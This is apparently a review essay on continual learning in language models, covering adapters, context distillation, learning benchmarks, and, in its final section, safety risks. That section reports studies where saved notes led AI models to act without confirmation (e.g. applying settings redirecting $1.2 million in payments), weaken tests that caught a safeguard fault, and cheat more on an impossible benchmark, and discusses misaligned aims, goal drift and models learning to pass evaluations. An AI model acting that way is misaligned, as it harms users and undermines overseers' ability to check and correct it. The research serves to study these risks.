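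On three classification tasks, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0%, compared with 57.5% for putting the user's whole history in the prompt and 50.5% for no personalization. Its lead over the full-history prompt is too small to mean much, but it took 40 milliseconds per answer instead of 462. The full-history prompt scored higher on news categories, 75.0% to 71.6%.

Adapters trained on one user at a time averaged 56.8%, and on two writing tasks they did worse than the unpersonalized model. In topic writing, their overlap score was 0.208, compared with 0.283 for the unpersonalized model. A generated adapter may avoid some of this harm because it draws on what the hypernetwork learned from other people. Training it on a wider range of users improved the results, while adding more users of the same kinds hardly helped.

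Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, asked how much of a user's adapter is specific to that user. They looked for directions of change that many users' adapters had in common. They found 32 directions, 0.8% of the possible total, that accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in the adapters of users left out of that search. Random directions accounted for less than 1%.

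They then built a system that shares almost everything across users. It uses each user's history and current question to select from a common stock of adapter parts, and training adjusts only eight numbers per user. The shared system did better than private adapters with 4.19 million numbers each on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks. At two bytes per number, the individually trained numbers for a million users would take up 16 MB, compared with 8.4 TB for the private adapters.

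This lowers storage costs, but it also suggests that the tasks require only narrow adjustments. If eight numbers are enough to adjust a model to a person's film tags and headlines, success on these tasks is little evidence that a model could learn a job. The 2024 experiments had the same limitation, since each user did only one kind of task.

Generated adapters have a privacy advantage. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a system that produces an adapter on the user's own device from a few pairs of requests and preferred answers. *vSFT* (2026) points out that if a firm also keeps the text from which it generates an adapter, people can store and edit the adapter as ordinary language and turn it into weights only when they need it. That would make a personal model much easier to inspect and correct than one whose training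 data is no longer available.

### Why rereading a document isn't enough

Training a model directly on a body of text works badly in practice, although it seems simpler than adapting a model to a user. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked a model questions about short passages it could not see while answering. It answered 32.7% correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself.

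In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) found something similar with long documents. When they trained a small store of numbers to predict each next word of a document, the model memorized the document almost perfectly but did poorly on questions that required anything other than repeating the text.

Context distillation trains the model on using the text instead. For a question q and some material c, it reduces

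KL( p_teacher(y | q, c) ‖ p_student(y | q) )

where y is an answer. The teacher and student work as in Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation, except that the teacher has the material itself in its context window instead of an expert's answer.

Context distillation requires training questions, which a new document doesn't come with. Eyuboglu and colleagues have the model write them. The model reads one piece of the document at a time and generates a conversation with itself, prompted to, for example, summarize the piece or suggest uses for it. The researchers then use these conversations to train a cartridge, a small key-value cache that replaces the much larger one the document would need. The model's weights don't change.

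Cartridges performed as well as putting the document in the context window and used, on average, 38.6 times less memory. They also worked on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with very few speakers or written sources, although the model's context window held only 128,000 tokens. But each cartridge took about 30 minutes to train on eight high-end processors, so the method suits documents that people consult often and that rarely change.

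### Thirty discount rules

The third method, described by Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, concentrates on applying rules rather than recalling facts. It starts with a text and three sample questions:

1. A model splits the text into separate rules or facts.
2. It picks a few that belong together and writes a question to which they apply.
3. It checks every rule against the question and keeps only those that are relevant.
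4. It answers with those rules in view, and context distillation trains it to give the same answer without them.

In one test, the model had to calculate the price of a shopping cart under 30 discount rules. Training on just the three sample questions gave 3% accuracy. Training on 8,000 generated questions gave 30% when the teacher model was shown all the rules every time, and 36% when it was shown only the relevant ones. The 36% was also better than the original model's accuracy with all 30 rules in its prompt, presumably because rules that didn't apply had not interfered with the teacher's output.

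On a 20,000-token set of basketball trading rules, the method did about as well as putting the rules in the prompt. On Kalamang translation, it scored 24.5 on a quality scale, compared with 19.1 for a cartridge trained on the same amount of data and 15.9 for no training. Putting the book in the context window still worked better.

The least successful test is the most informative about skill acquisition. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, solved only 4.5% of the shopping problems with the rules in its context, and 3.4% after training moved the rules into its weights. By the criterion that *Cortex* proposed, the model lacked a capability rather than a memory, and the training didn't supply it. Context distillation can make permanent what a model can do with a text, so it works best when the model is already competent.

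### A model that writes its own lessons

In all these methods, people decide what kind of practice material the model should write. SEAL, a system from Zweiger and colleagues, learns this instead. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which are used to train an adapter. The adapted model then answers questions without the passage. An outer loop, a form of meta-learning, trains the original model to write more lists like the ones that led to the best scores.

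The table shows the percentage of questions that a 7-billion-weight model answered correctly without seeing the text:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

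SEAL's lists were at least as useful as those of a much stronger model. Still, the trained model missed more than half the questions, even though it could understand the passages well when they were in its context window. For facts like these, keeping the passage takes less compute and is more reliable than updating the weights.

Zweiger and colleagues also used ARC puzzles. Here the model chose how to rotate or flip the examples and how long to train on them, instead of writing lessons. With the examples only in its prompt, a 1-billion-weight model solved none of eight puzzles. When it trained with settings it chose itself, it succeeded in 20% of attempts before the outer loop and 72.5% after it. With settings designed by people, it solved all eight. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with those human-designed settings, so the result shows that a model can learn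 to set up its own training, not that it became good at ARC.

To measure forgetting, SEAL learned eight passages in a row and was retested on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on old passages declined gradually but did not collapse completely. SEAL had no protection against forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) adds some by testing each proposed update and rejecting or shrinking those that would make the model forget too much.

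There are two other obstacles to using SEAL at work. Testing a single list takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves training and testing a model, and one round of the outer loop needed 750 such runs. Each passage also came with questions and correct answers, which an accounting firm's email would not have, though the researchers suggest that a model could write its own test questions while it still has the text in view.

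### One adapter at a time

Of the four abilities, these methods supply personalization most directly, at least for style and simple preferences. They also provide some persistent memory, though a prompt or a written note often works just as well. The evidence that they can teach a model new skills is weaker. *Parametric Skills* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to turn a written description of a skill into an adapter, but someone must first be able to describe the skill. This might work for what is in the manual for a firm's software, but not for the judgement an accountant develops over six months of using it.

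Detaching an adapter restores the original model exactly, but while attached it can interfere with abilities unrelated to its subject, so its resistance to forgetting is easy to overestimate. When Eyuboglu and colleagues stored a document in a LoRA adapter, the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter got larger. When they used a key-value cache instead, the score fell only to 54.3%.

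Adapters trained separately may not work together either. Suppose a weight is 1 in the original model, but the best value for both a client and a manager is 3. Each user's adapter adds 2, so using both adapters together raises the weight to 5. Averaging the adapters would bring this weight to 3, but it would also halve any change that only one of them makes.

Cartridges are more flexible. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of cartridges trained on different companies' annual reports, and the model could answer questions that needed both reports. Generated adapters may also be easier to combine, because they come from the same hypernetwork. *Latent Merger* (2026) finds that they resemble one another more than separately trained adapters do. It combines the hypernetwork's internal summaries of several documents, then generates a single adapter from the result. *LatentSkill* (2026), which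 does something similar for written skills, reports that how well its adapters combine depends on how well they are aligned.

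## What benchmarks show about partial progress

An adapter can match one manager's taste without making a model better at learning new software. It is hard to tell from ordinary benchmark scores whether improving one ability also improves the others, because a system can score higher without learning anything from experience. If our accounting firm replaces its assistant with a stronger model, the new one will probably close more clients' books in its first week, but it may do no better in its tenth week than in its first.

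One remedy is to score memory separately. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published "A Definition of AGI", which compares models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. Mathematics rose from 4% to the full 10% and reasoning from 0% to 7%, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes retaining facts, user preferences and learned procedures. The paper counts the context window as working memory, so a longer one doesn't raise the storage score.

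At least by this strict measure, lasting memory didn't improve despite almost two and a half years of general progress, so the scores can't show whether better memory would improve the other abilities.

### Measuring what experience adds

A more direct method is to run the same system through the same tasks twice. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts fresh on every task. The gain is the first score minus the second. Normalized gain divides this by the room the system had for improvement:

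normalized gain = (average score with experience − average fresh score) / (maximum score − average fresh score)

Suppose three assistants do the firm's work, and the maximum score is 100:

| Assistant | Fresh start | With experience | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| C | 80 | 90 | 10 | 50% |

A scores higher than B but has learned nothing. C gained fewer points than B but captured more of what was available to it.

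### Six jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) applied this measure to 301 tasks in six domains. The tasks in each domain share a structure that a model can't know from its training and has to discover as it works. Two or three experts in each domain checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

| Domain | Tasks | What the system can discover | What changes along the way |
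|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | How an unfamiliar store of product reviews names its tables and records prices | After question 20, new columns appear while some outdated ones remain |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, including those that are silent at the moment | More channels become active in two stages |
| Programming | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are | A second software project replaces the first after nine tasks |
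| Disease survival | 20 | Which traits predict how long patients live | Five studies each use different variables and codes |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and price effects at a furniture chain | The store with visible data rotates, and irrelevant columns come and go |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | The opponent changes four times, twice to an earlier type |

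Scoring depends on the domain. For each database question, the system may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer gets a score equal to the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer gets zero. A system that remembers where the prices are should need fewer queries.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a method for keeping experience. The simplest method was to leave the whole history in the context window. Other combinations used a notepad that the model rewrites, or the memory systems Mem0 and ACE. Two used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, which summarize a conversation when it gets long. The researchers ran all but Codex through each domain five times, shuffling the tasks where their order could be changed.

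Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history did best, achieving 25.4% of the available gain. The next table shows the normalized gain of six combinations in each domain, calculated from the published totals.

| Domain | Sonnet, full history | Sonnet, Claude Code | Sonnet, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71% | 65% | 75% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
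| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 11% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 23% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Programming | 23% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Disease survival | 7% | −13% | 16% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Average | 25.4% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 20.1% | 20.2% | 8.6% |

The overall winner succeeded by doing reasonably well in most domains, though it didn't come first in any. Sales forecasts account for almost half of its total. Without them, its average would be 16%.

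The GPT-5.4 columns come closest to testing a single change to a system. Replacing the full history with Mem0 raised the gain on database questions from 24% to 36% but cut it on radio monitoring from 38% to 20%. A database fact such as "prices are in cents" fits easily into a short saved memory, while a map of radio channels has to combine many scans, and Mem0 may have failed to retrieve some of them. The gain on programming appeared to rise even more, but scores varied so much between runs that the increase could be chance.

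A negative gain means that a system did worse with its experience than without it. In poker, Sonnet won little more than a third as much with a notepad as it did from a fresh start, perhaps because it kept applying notes about one opponent to the next. Its 16% gain on disease survival means that its predictions were better with notes than without them, but they were still worse than predicting each study's average for everyone.

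### How far to trust the 25%

The 25.4% probably makes the systems look worse at learning than they are. A perfect score on the database questions would require answering every question correctly without exploratory queries, even the first, when nobody could know what the tables contain. A perfect programming score would require fixing every bug in a single step, and the poker maximum assumes that the player already knows each opponent's strategy. Nobody has yet published how much of the available gain a person would capture, though Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the test's public page, says a human baseline is under way for some tasks.

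The baseline adds some uncertainty too, because Asawa and colleagues ran each system from a fresh start only once per domain. A lucky or unlucky run would distort every gain calculated from it.

The paper concludes that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. This clearly holds for ACE, which cost $62.80 for a full run, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its full history. It doesn't hold for Mem0, which did as well on average as GPT-5.4 with its full history, for about the same cost. Snorkel AI's leaderboard, whose figures differ slightly from the paper's, puts Mem0 ahead, 22.4% to 18.9%.

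The leaderboard still lists only the original 12 systems. Snorkel AI has published scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on other benchmarks, but not on this one. None of the 12 updates its model's weights, so the results provide a lot of evidence about notes and long context, but none about whether an adapter or self-distillation would have produced more even gains.

### Separating stability from plasticity

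Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into stability and plasticity. They divide a domain's tasks into stretches during which conditions stay the same. For example, the questions before the database changed form one stretch, and those after it form another. On the first task of a new stretch, a system can rely only on what it learned earlier, so a gain there indicates stability. A gain on the remaining tasks indicates plasticity, since the system has by then had some experience with the new conditions.

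Let f be the share of tasks that come first in a stretch, and H the maximum score minus the average fresh score. Then

stability = f × (average gain on first tasks) / H

plasticity = (1 − f) × (average gain on the other tasks) / H

and the two add up to the normalized gain. Suppose an assistant does five tasks for one client and five for another, and H is 50 points. If it gains 5 points on average on the two first tasks and 25 on the other eight, its stability is 0.2 × 5/50 = 2% and its plasticity is 0.8 × 25/50 = 40%.

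Even if the system also gained 25 points on the first tasks, its stability would be only 10%, because there are so few of them. Its stability can therefore be compared with another system's, but not with its own plasticity. The estimate also rests on very little data, since by this definition only question 21 shows whether knowledge of the database survived the change.

With these reservations, the systems with the most stability were not always the ones with the most plasticity. Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Sonnet showed the most plasticity with its full history and with Claude Code. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated work under the same conditions.

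In one sales run, the agent was too plastic, giving its latest result more weight than the years of sales data it had seen. After a score of 0.945, it concluded that it had predicted too many sales in New York, and it forecast flat demand for a king-size bed frame over the next five years. After the next score, 0.936, it concluded that it had predicted too few, and it forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same bed.

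### Where stored experience gets lost

In the disease studies, another agent had notes on several earlier studies when it reached the fifteenth of its 20 tasks, which was to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The new data didn't include the traits that defined 28 of the groups, although earlier studies had covered those traits. The agent decided that the 28 groups didn't apply and gave them all the same figures.

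The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides learning from stored experience into four steps: preserving the experience, finding it again, using it in reasoning, and doing better as a result. It suggests that the least reliable step limits the whole process. In this case, the agent had preserved the evidence but didn't use it, so a larger notepad would not have helped.

An experiment in the survey shows how two of the steps, storing and reading, depend on each other. The experiment tested a language model on questions about long conversations, and varied how much of the history the model stored and how much it could read before answering. Raising the reading limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the score by 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of the history, and by 3.8 points, about four times as much, when it held everything.

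This supports a weak version of the bottleneck claim, in which progress on one component can have little effect until another improves. But the experiment covers one ability, recall of past conversations, and the components are parts of a memory system.

Whether experience helps also depends on what the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in programming, research and language problems. The first was designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful later, while the second didn't guarantee this. Differences in how well memory designs learned were clearer with the first kind. With the second, and on new tasks reserved for testing, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse.

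A company that tests an assistant on unrelated jobs may wrongly conclude that its memory is useless, when nothing from one job could have helped with the next. Testing on closely linked jobs may lead the company to overestimate how well the assistant will learn in ordinary use.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in five domains, each with 100 linked tasks that become harder and offer more chances to reuse skills. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but the benefit varied a lot between models and domains. *Continual Learning Exam* is stricter, requiring agents to pass each level to unlock the next. One weak ability can therefore hold down the whole score, and fixing it could look like a breakthrough.

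### Learning from an answer or an explanation

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final test the same and varies what the model experienced beforehand. The results suggest that even skill acquisition isn't a single ability.

In one part, a model can ask up to 20 questions to work out the hidden explanation of a strange story. It either starts with no practice or has already worked through six other stories and seen their solutions. Those solutions don't explain the new story, but they may suggest a better way of asking questions, such as checking early whether an object is what it seems to be.

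In another part, the model tries a calculation and then learns the correct answer, either alone or with an explanation and working code. It then has to do the same calculation with different inputs. Here are the scores of the five models that took both parts, with unanswered calculations counted as wrong:

| Model | Story score, cold | Story score, after six others | Calculations, given the answer only | Calculations, given an explanation and code |
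|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.6 | 44.4 | 32% | 64% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | 10% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | 6% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.4 | 15.3 | 0% | 90% |

Qwen gained the most from earlier stories, and only its gain clearly differed from zero. It was also the best at using a full explanation, but it could rarely reconstruct a method from the answer alone. Gemini was much better at reconstructing methods but gained little from the stories.

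The last column probably overstates what the models learned, because they could adapt the code they had just seen. Help also hid the models' weaknesses on the stories. Qwen scored about 86 when it saw most or all of a model dialogue about the story. Without such hints, its score fell to 37, even though the six earlier solutions were still in its context window.

Cheng and colleagues also had models run a simulated vending business for a year. In the version without incidents such as phishing or broken machines, Doubao finished with a $495 profit, but its balance over the year averaged a $10 loss because it recovered late. This test doesn't include a comparison with models starting fresh, so it shows how well models sustain a job rather than how much they learn from it.

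### Faster research, similar results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng et al., 2026) tested AI agents on small machine-learning research problems, such as forecasting electricity use. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a solution. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files from earlier, related problems, while the other started afresh each time.

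They measured the quality of the final solution and how early the agent found good ones. For the second measure, they averaged the best score so far over the half hour. An agent that finds a solution worth 80 after 5 minutes and never improves on it scores 80 × 25/30, or about 67. One that finds it after 15 minutes scores 40, although both end with the same solution quality.

| Agent | Gain in search, in points | Gain in final result, in points |
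|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience helped every agent find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet's final results were much better. Across the five agents, experience gave an average lead of 24 points after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution earlier or from that solution being better. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of that first solution, no agent kept an advantage, so the agents had not learned to make better improvements afterwards.

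Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved their final results less than the older Claude and GPT models did, because they already did well from a fresh start. This complicates Patel's argument, because on short tasks a stronger frozen model can partly replace learning on the job. That may not hold over six months in an office, where much of the necessary knowledge is private.

A further experiment was designed to separate useful knowledge from other effects of keeping a session open. The agent began every task in a new session and received written lessons from related tasks, lessons from unrelated ones, or none. Compared with unrelated lessons, relevant ones improved the first solutions of three agents but slowed their search for better ones. They made Sonnet's first solutions worse but sped up its search. Relevant lessons didn't reliably improve any agent's final result. Some of Sonnet's lessons were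 so specific that it kept using a weaker type of model.

These results are fairly tentative because each sequence had only three to five problems and most comparisons used a single pair of runs. Three repeated comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar final results, but its gains in search varied by up to 7 points, about as much as its average gain.

### A test of the one-breakthrough view

None of these studies set out to test whether continual learning is one ability. A good test would make a single change to a system, such as a new way of updating its weights, and measure several kinds of learning before and after. The survey proposes retention, adaptation and transfer. Our accounting firm would also care about personalization. The test could go like this:

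- For retention, teach the assistant a client's accounting method and test it immediately. Then give it a month's worth of other work and test it again. If it first gained 20 points over a fresh start and later gains 5, it has retained a quarter of the benefit.
- For adaptation, change the depreciation rule without announcing it. Count how many tasks the assistant needs to recover, and check that its other work doesn't get worse.
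- For transfer, give it a new client whose books need the same method but share no answers with the old ones.
- For personalization, have it work for two managers with opposite preferences, and see whether it follows each one without mixing them up.

The researchers would repeat all this in unrelated fields such as programming and medicine. They would test both the old and the new version of the system with and without experience, giving each the same model, tools, reading limit and computing time. Otherwise a general improvement could be mistaken for better learning. Suppose the old version scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 52 with experience, while the new one scores 60 and 68. The new version scores higher in both conditions, but with experience each version gained 20% of the points it had left to gain.

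If one change improved all four kinds of learning in most fields, that would be strong evidence for a shared mechanism or a shared bottleneck. Researchers would have to study how the change worked to tell which. If it didn't improve all four, the result would be harder to interpret, because a different change might have succeeded.

No published result comes close to passing. Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation is probably the best candidate, since it helped models both learn new skills and retain old abilities in three fields. But they didn't test personalization or whether one skill made the next easier to learn. The adapter in *Continual-ARC* helped with both familiar and unfamiliar rules, but only in one kind of puzzle. In *Continual Learning Bench*, changing how a system kept its experience typically helped in some domains and hurt in others. Asawa and colleagues want other researchers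 to submit methods that update the weights, which would at least test the two main approaches on the same six jobs.

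## Which forms of learning dangerous autonomous AI would need

No published method has improved all four abilities at once, but an AI system may not need all four to do serious harm. An agent that carries out one attack and then shuts down needs to learn much less than one that founds a new science.

### Four scenarios

AI safety researchers worry about several kinds of autonomous AI, meaning systems that act for long stretches without a person approving each step. Here is how far four of them depend on each ability:

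| Scenario | Persistent memory | Skill acquisition | Personalization | Resistance to forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent carries out a long harmful task | Needed only if the task outgrows the context window | Hardly needed if training already covered the skills | Not needed | Not needed, since the weights can stay fixed |
| An agent pursues an aim over many sessions | Essential for plans and progress, though the aim itself may come from training | Helpful when circumstances change | Helpful for persuading particular people | Needed in its notes, which must survive repeated rewriting |
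| AI automates AI research | Essential, but many copies can share one record of results | Disputed, because much of the work uses existing ideas | Not needed | Needed if the model keeps training on its own work |
| A system masters unfamiliar fields without developers retraining it | Essential, since mastery takes longer than one session | Essential by definition | Not needed | Essential, because later ideas build on earlier ones |

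These are judgements rather than measurements. Only the last scenario clearly requires three abilities together. In the earlier multiplication example, one weak ability kept an accounting assistant from finishing most of its work, so withholding one ability might also prevent a system from mastering new fields. But it would do little to stop a frozen model from carrying out a single harmful task it already has the skills for.

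### How AI 2027 uses learning

*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, is mainly about automated research. A fictional company first speeds up its research by half with a model called Agent-1. Agent-2 then trains every day on data the previous day's version produced, and triples the pace. With its help, the company gives Agent-3 a memory made of numbers instead of text and a better way to learn from its hardest work. Agent-4 turns out to have different aims from the company's.

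Progress in the scenario is gradual and then sudden, but research speeds up before the learning methods change much. The scenario isn't evidence that events will go this way, but if it is roughly right, a government that waited for full continual learning before worrying about automated research would start too late.

### Learning that builds on itself

Steven Byrnes makes the best case for worrying most about a system that can master new fields. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he reserves the term "real" continual learning for systems that gain new ways of thinking as well as new information. His examples include the human brain and AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned board games by playing against itself. These systems can work out things nobody has shown them and build on the results. Byrnes argues that no set of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that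 turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

Byrnes imagines sealing Amodei's country of geniuses in its data center for the equivalent of a century. Human geniuses would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he thinks frozen language models would not, however long their context windows.

Byrnes proposes a test in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A language model chooses each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which builds on the ones below. A model trained on linear algebra can recognize a matrix in its early layers and use its later layers for harder ideas. A model new to the subject would have to make sense of matrices, then of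 multiplying them, then of everything that depends on that, all in one pass. It would face the same problem with the same weights for the next token.

A commenter on the essay replies that the model could write down what it had worked out and read it back, which would give it many more steps. The commenter adds that reinforcement learning might teach the model to write explanations that its own early layers could absorb quickly. Byrnes answers that such an explanation is only another page of the textbook.

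Nobody has run the experiment. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games is some evidence for the commenter's view, because the later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. But those games use a few simple ideas, while linear algebra has dozens that depend on one another.

If Byrnes is right, a system with real continual learning could develop abilities that its makers never trained or tested, and it might not behave like today's models. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was surprised that Claude Code was so capable and still friendly. Byrnes expects the next generation of AI, which he calls brainlike AGI, to be qualitatively different, and he thinks we should expect superintelligence to be ruthless.

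The separate abilities are also hardest to distinguish in this scenario, since a system can't build on ideas it has lost. Byrnes does warn against reading his essay as an argument that language models can't reach superintelligence.

### What frozen models can do already

Byrnes's reasoning suggests that a model can do a lot without learning. He argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code could finish an eight-hour programming task by recombining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. A model could presumably carry out a harmful task made up of familiar steps in the same way.

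The commenter makes a similar point about AI research. Fields such as statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, and many easy improvements remain, so a model might automate the work without having to invent anything as deep as linear algebra.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the options to flight, which engineers achieved without flapping wings. The paper says it is plausible that frozen models with good notes, search and long context windows will be enough for any practical purpose, which would include harmful purposes.

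Models with frozen weights can also learn from one another. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had shared messages with each other during the July incident at the AI company Hugging Face. One copy can pass a discovery to the next in text, so a group of agents can pool some of its experience even if no single agent learns anything lasting.

### When harmless memories make a model less careful

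A partial ability can also cause unintended harm. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested what six frozen models do with notes about harmless requests. Five of the models were versions of Claude, and the sixth was GPT-5.6.

In the main experiment, a user asked for one of 20 minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it in one of six ways not to bother asking. The model finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

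A fresh session then started with that note and a much riskier task. In 200 of these tasks, the model could discover a reason to check with the user before acting. In another 100, an optional test would have revealed the problem without the user's help. An AI judge gave the chores a median stakes rating of 2 out of 10 and the later tasks a 9.

After one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user did "not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Its next task was to apply settings that would send about $1.2 million in supplier payments to an unverified account. It applied the settings in all ten attempts with the note, but questioned the account in all ten attempts without it.

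This table shows how often the Claude models acted without asking in 100 tasks from everyday life:

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The results for programming tasks were similar. GPT-5.6, which the researchers tested separately, also became less careful with notes.

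Liang and colleagues distinguish two causes. A model may write a note that is too broad, or it may apply an accurate memory too broadly. For the first, suppose that acting without asking is right for one kind of task, c₀, and harmful for every other kind. A model that exactly follows the note "act without asking in c₀" does no harm. If the note says only "act without asking", the rate of harmful actions becomes

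P(x ≠ c₀)

where x is the next task. If a fifth of an assistant's work is of some other kind, it will act wrongly a fifth of the time. The transcripts show the second cause at work, because they preserved the original conversation and still made the models less careful.

An AI judge found that 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. But even the narrower notes led to unsafe actions in 79% of attempts, compared with 86% for the broadest. A person reading these notes would therefore have had trouble telling which were dangerous.

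Other kinds of memory also caused problems. After distressed users had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. In another experiment, models took notes while correctly updating outdated software tests, and were then given tests that had caught a real fault in a safeguard. In 82% of attempts, Sonnet 5 changed these tests so that they no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without notes.

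On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by cheating, the same kind of notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest of the Claude models, rose only from 18% to 19%.

The researchers scripted the conversations and designed the tasks to expose this failure, and they loaded the note automatically. A deployed assistant may have to find the relevant note among thousands. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. Fable 5's low rates suggest that lasting memory doesn't have to make a model careless, although the researchers don't explain why its rates were low.

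### Aims that change after testing

Memory could also change what a system is trying to achieve. In a variant of the main experiment, users asked for a chore and added only that the model should "prioritize speed here". Of the 575 notes that the Claude models wrote, 32 limited this instruction to the current task. A judge classed between 77% and 99% of each model's notes as lasting goals. These notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to between 51% and 72%, depending on the type of task. A preference for speed is a modest change of aim, and the experiment doesn't show a model developing a goal of its own.

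*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in Subramani and Arike's *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes three ways in which larger changes might happen:

- Developers lose control over what the model generalizes from. They choose its training material with care, but they don't choose what an accounting firm's staff will tell it.
- The model reasons about its own objectives and revises them, perhaps replacing several loose aims with one general principle.
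- Aims spread between copies through a shared memory or shared training.

According to the post, developers would also lose the advantage of applying safety measures last. Today they can apply these measures after the training that gives a model its abilities, and nothing the model learns in use can overwrite them in the weights.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, express the problem for testing in one formula. A system draws its answer to an input x from the distribution

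p(· | z, x)

where z is everything it carries with it, including its weights and memories. In a frozen system with no memory, z never changes, so a test before release remains informative. In a system that learns, each customer's copy acquires its own z. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a case from ordinary training in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. That was harmless, but it shows how a change in one tendency can affect another that seems unrelated.

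The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives a more worrying hypothetical example. Users of a programming assistant object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, even when a user is lying. Continuous testing might not solve this, because the assistant could learn from the tests how to pass them.

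### Leaving the ability out

In February 2026, Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, asked Amodei how firmly millions of agents would keep their values once they learned continuously. Amodei said that fixed weights make the problem easier for now because every copy is like the same person. He said continual learning would create new problems in aligning a system's aims with people's, and he doubted that it was necessary. He suggested that the way to make AI safe might be "by not having them do continual learning". He was sceptical of international treaties in general but thought one that ruled out a particular path might have a chance.

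A treaty would matter because a company that gave up the ability alone might lose customers to one that didn't.

If continual learning is several capabilities rather than one discovery, governments have to decide which of them a treaty should restrict. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort these capabilities into three levels: learning within a session, learning through an external store such as saved notes, and learning through changes to the system's parameters, such as its weights.

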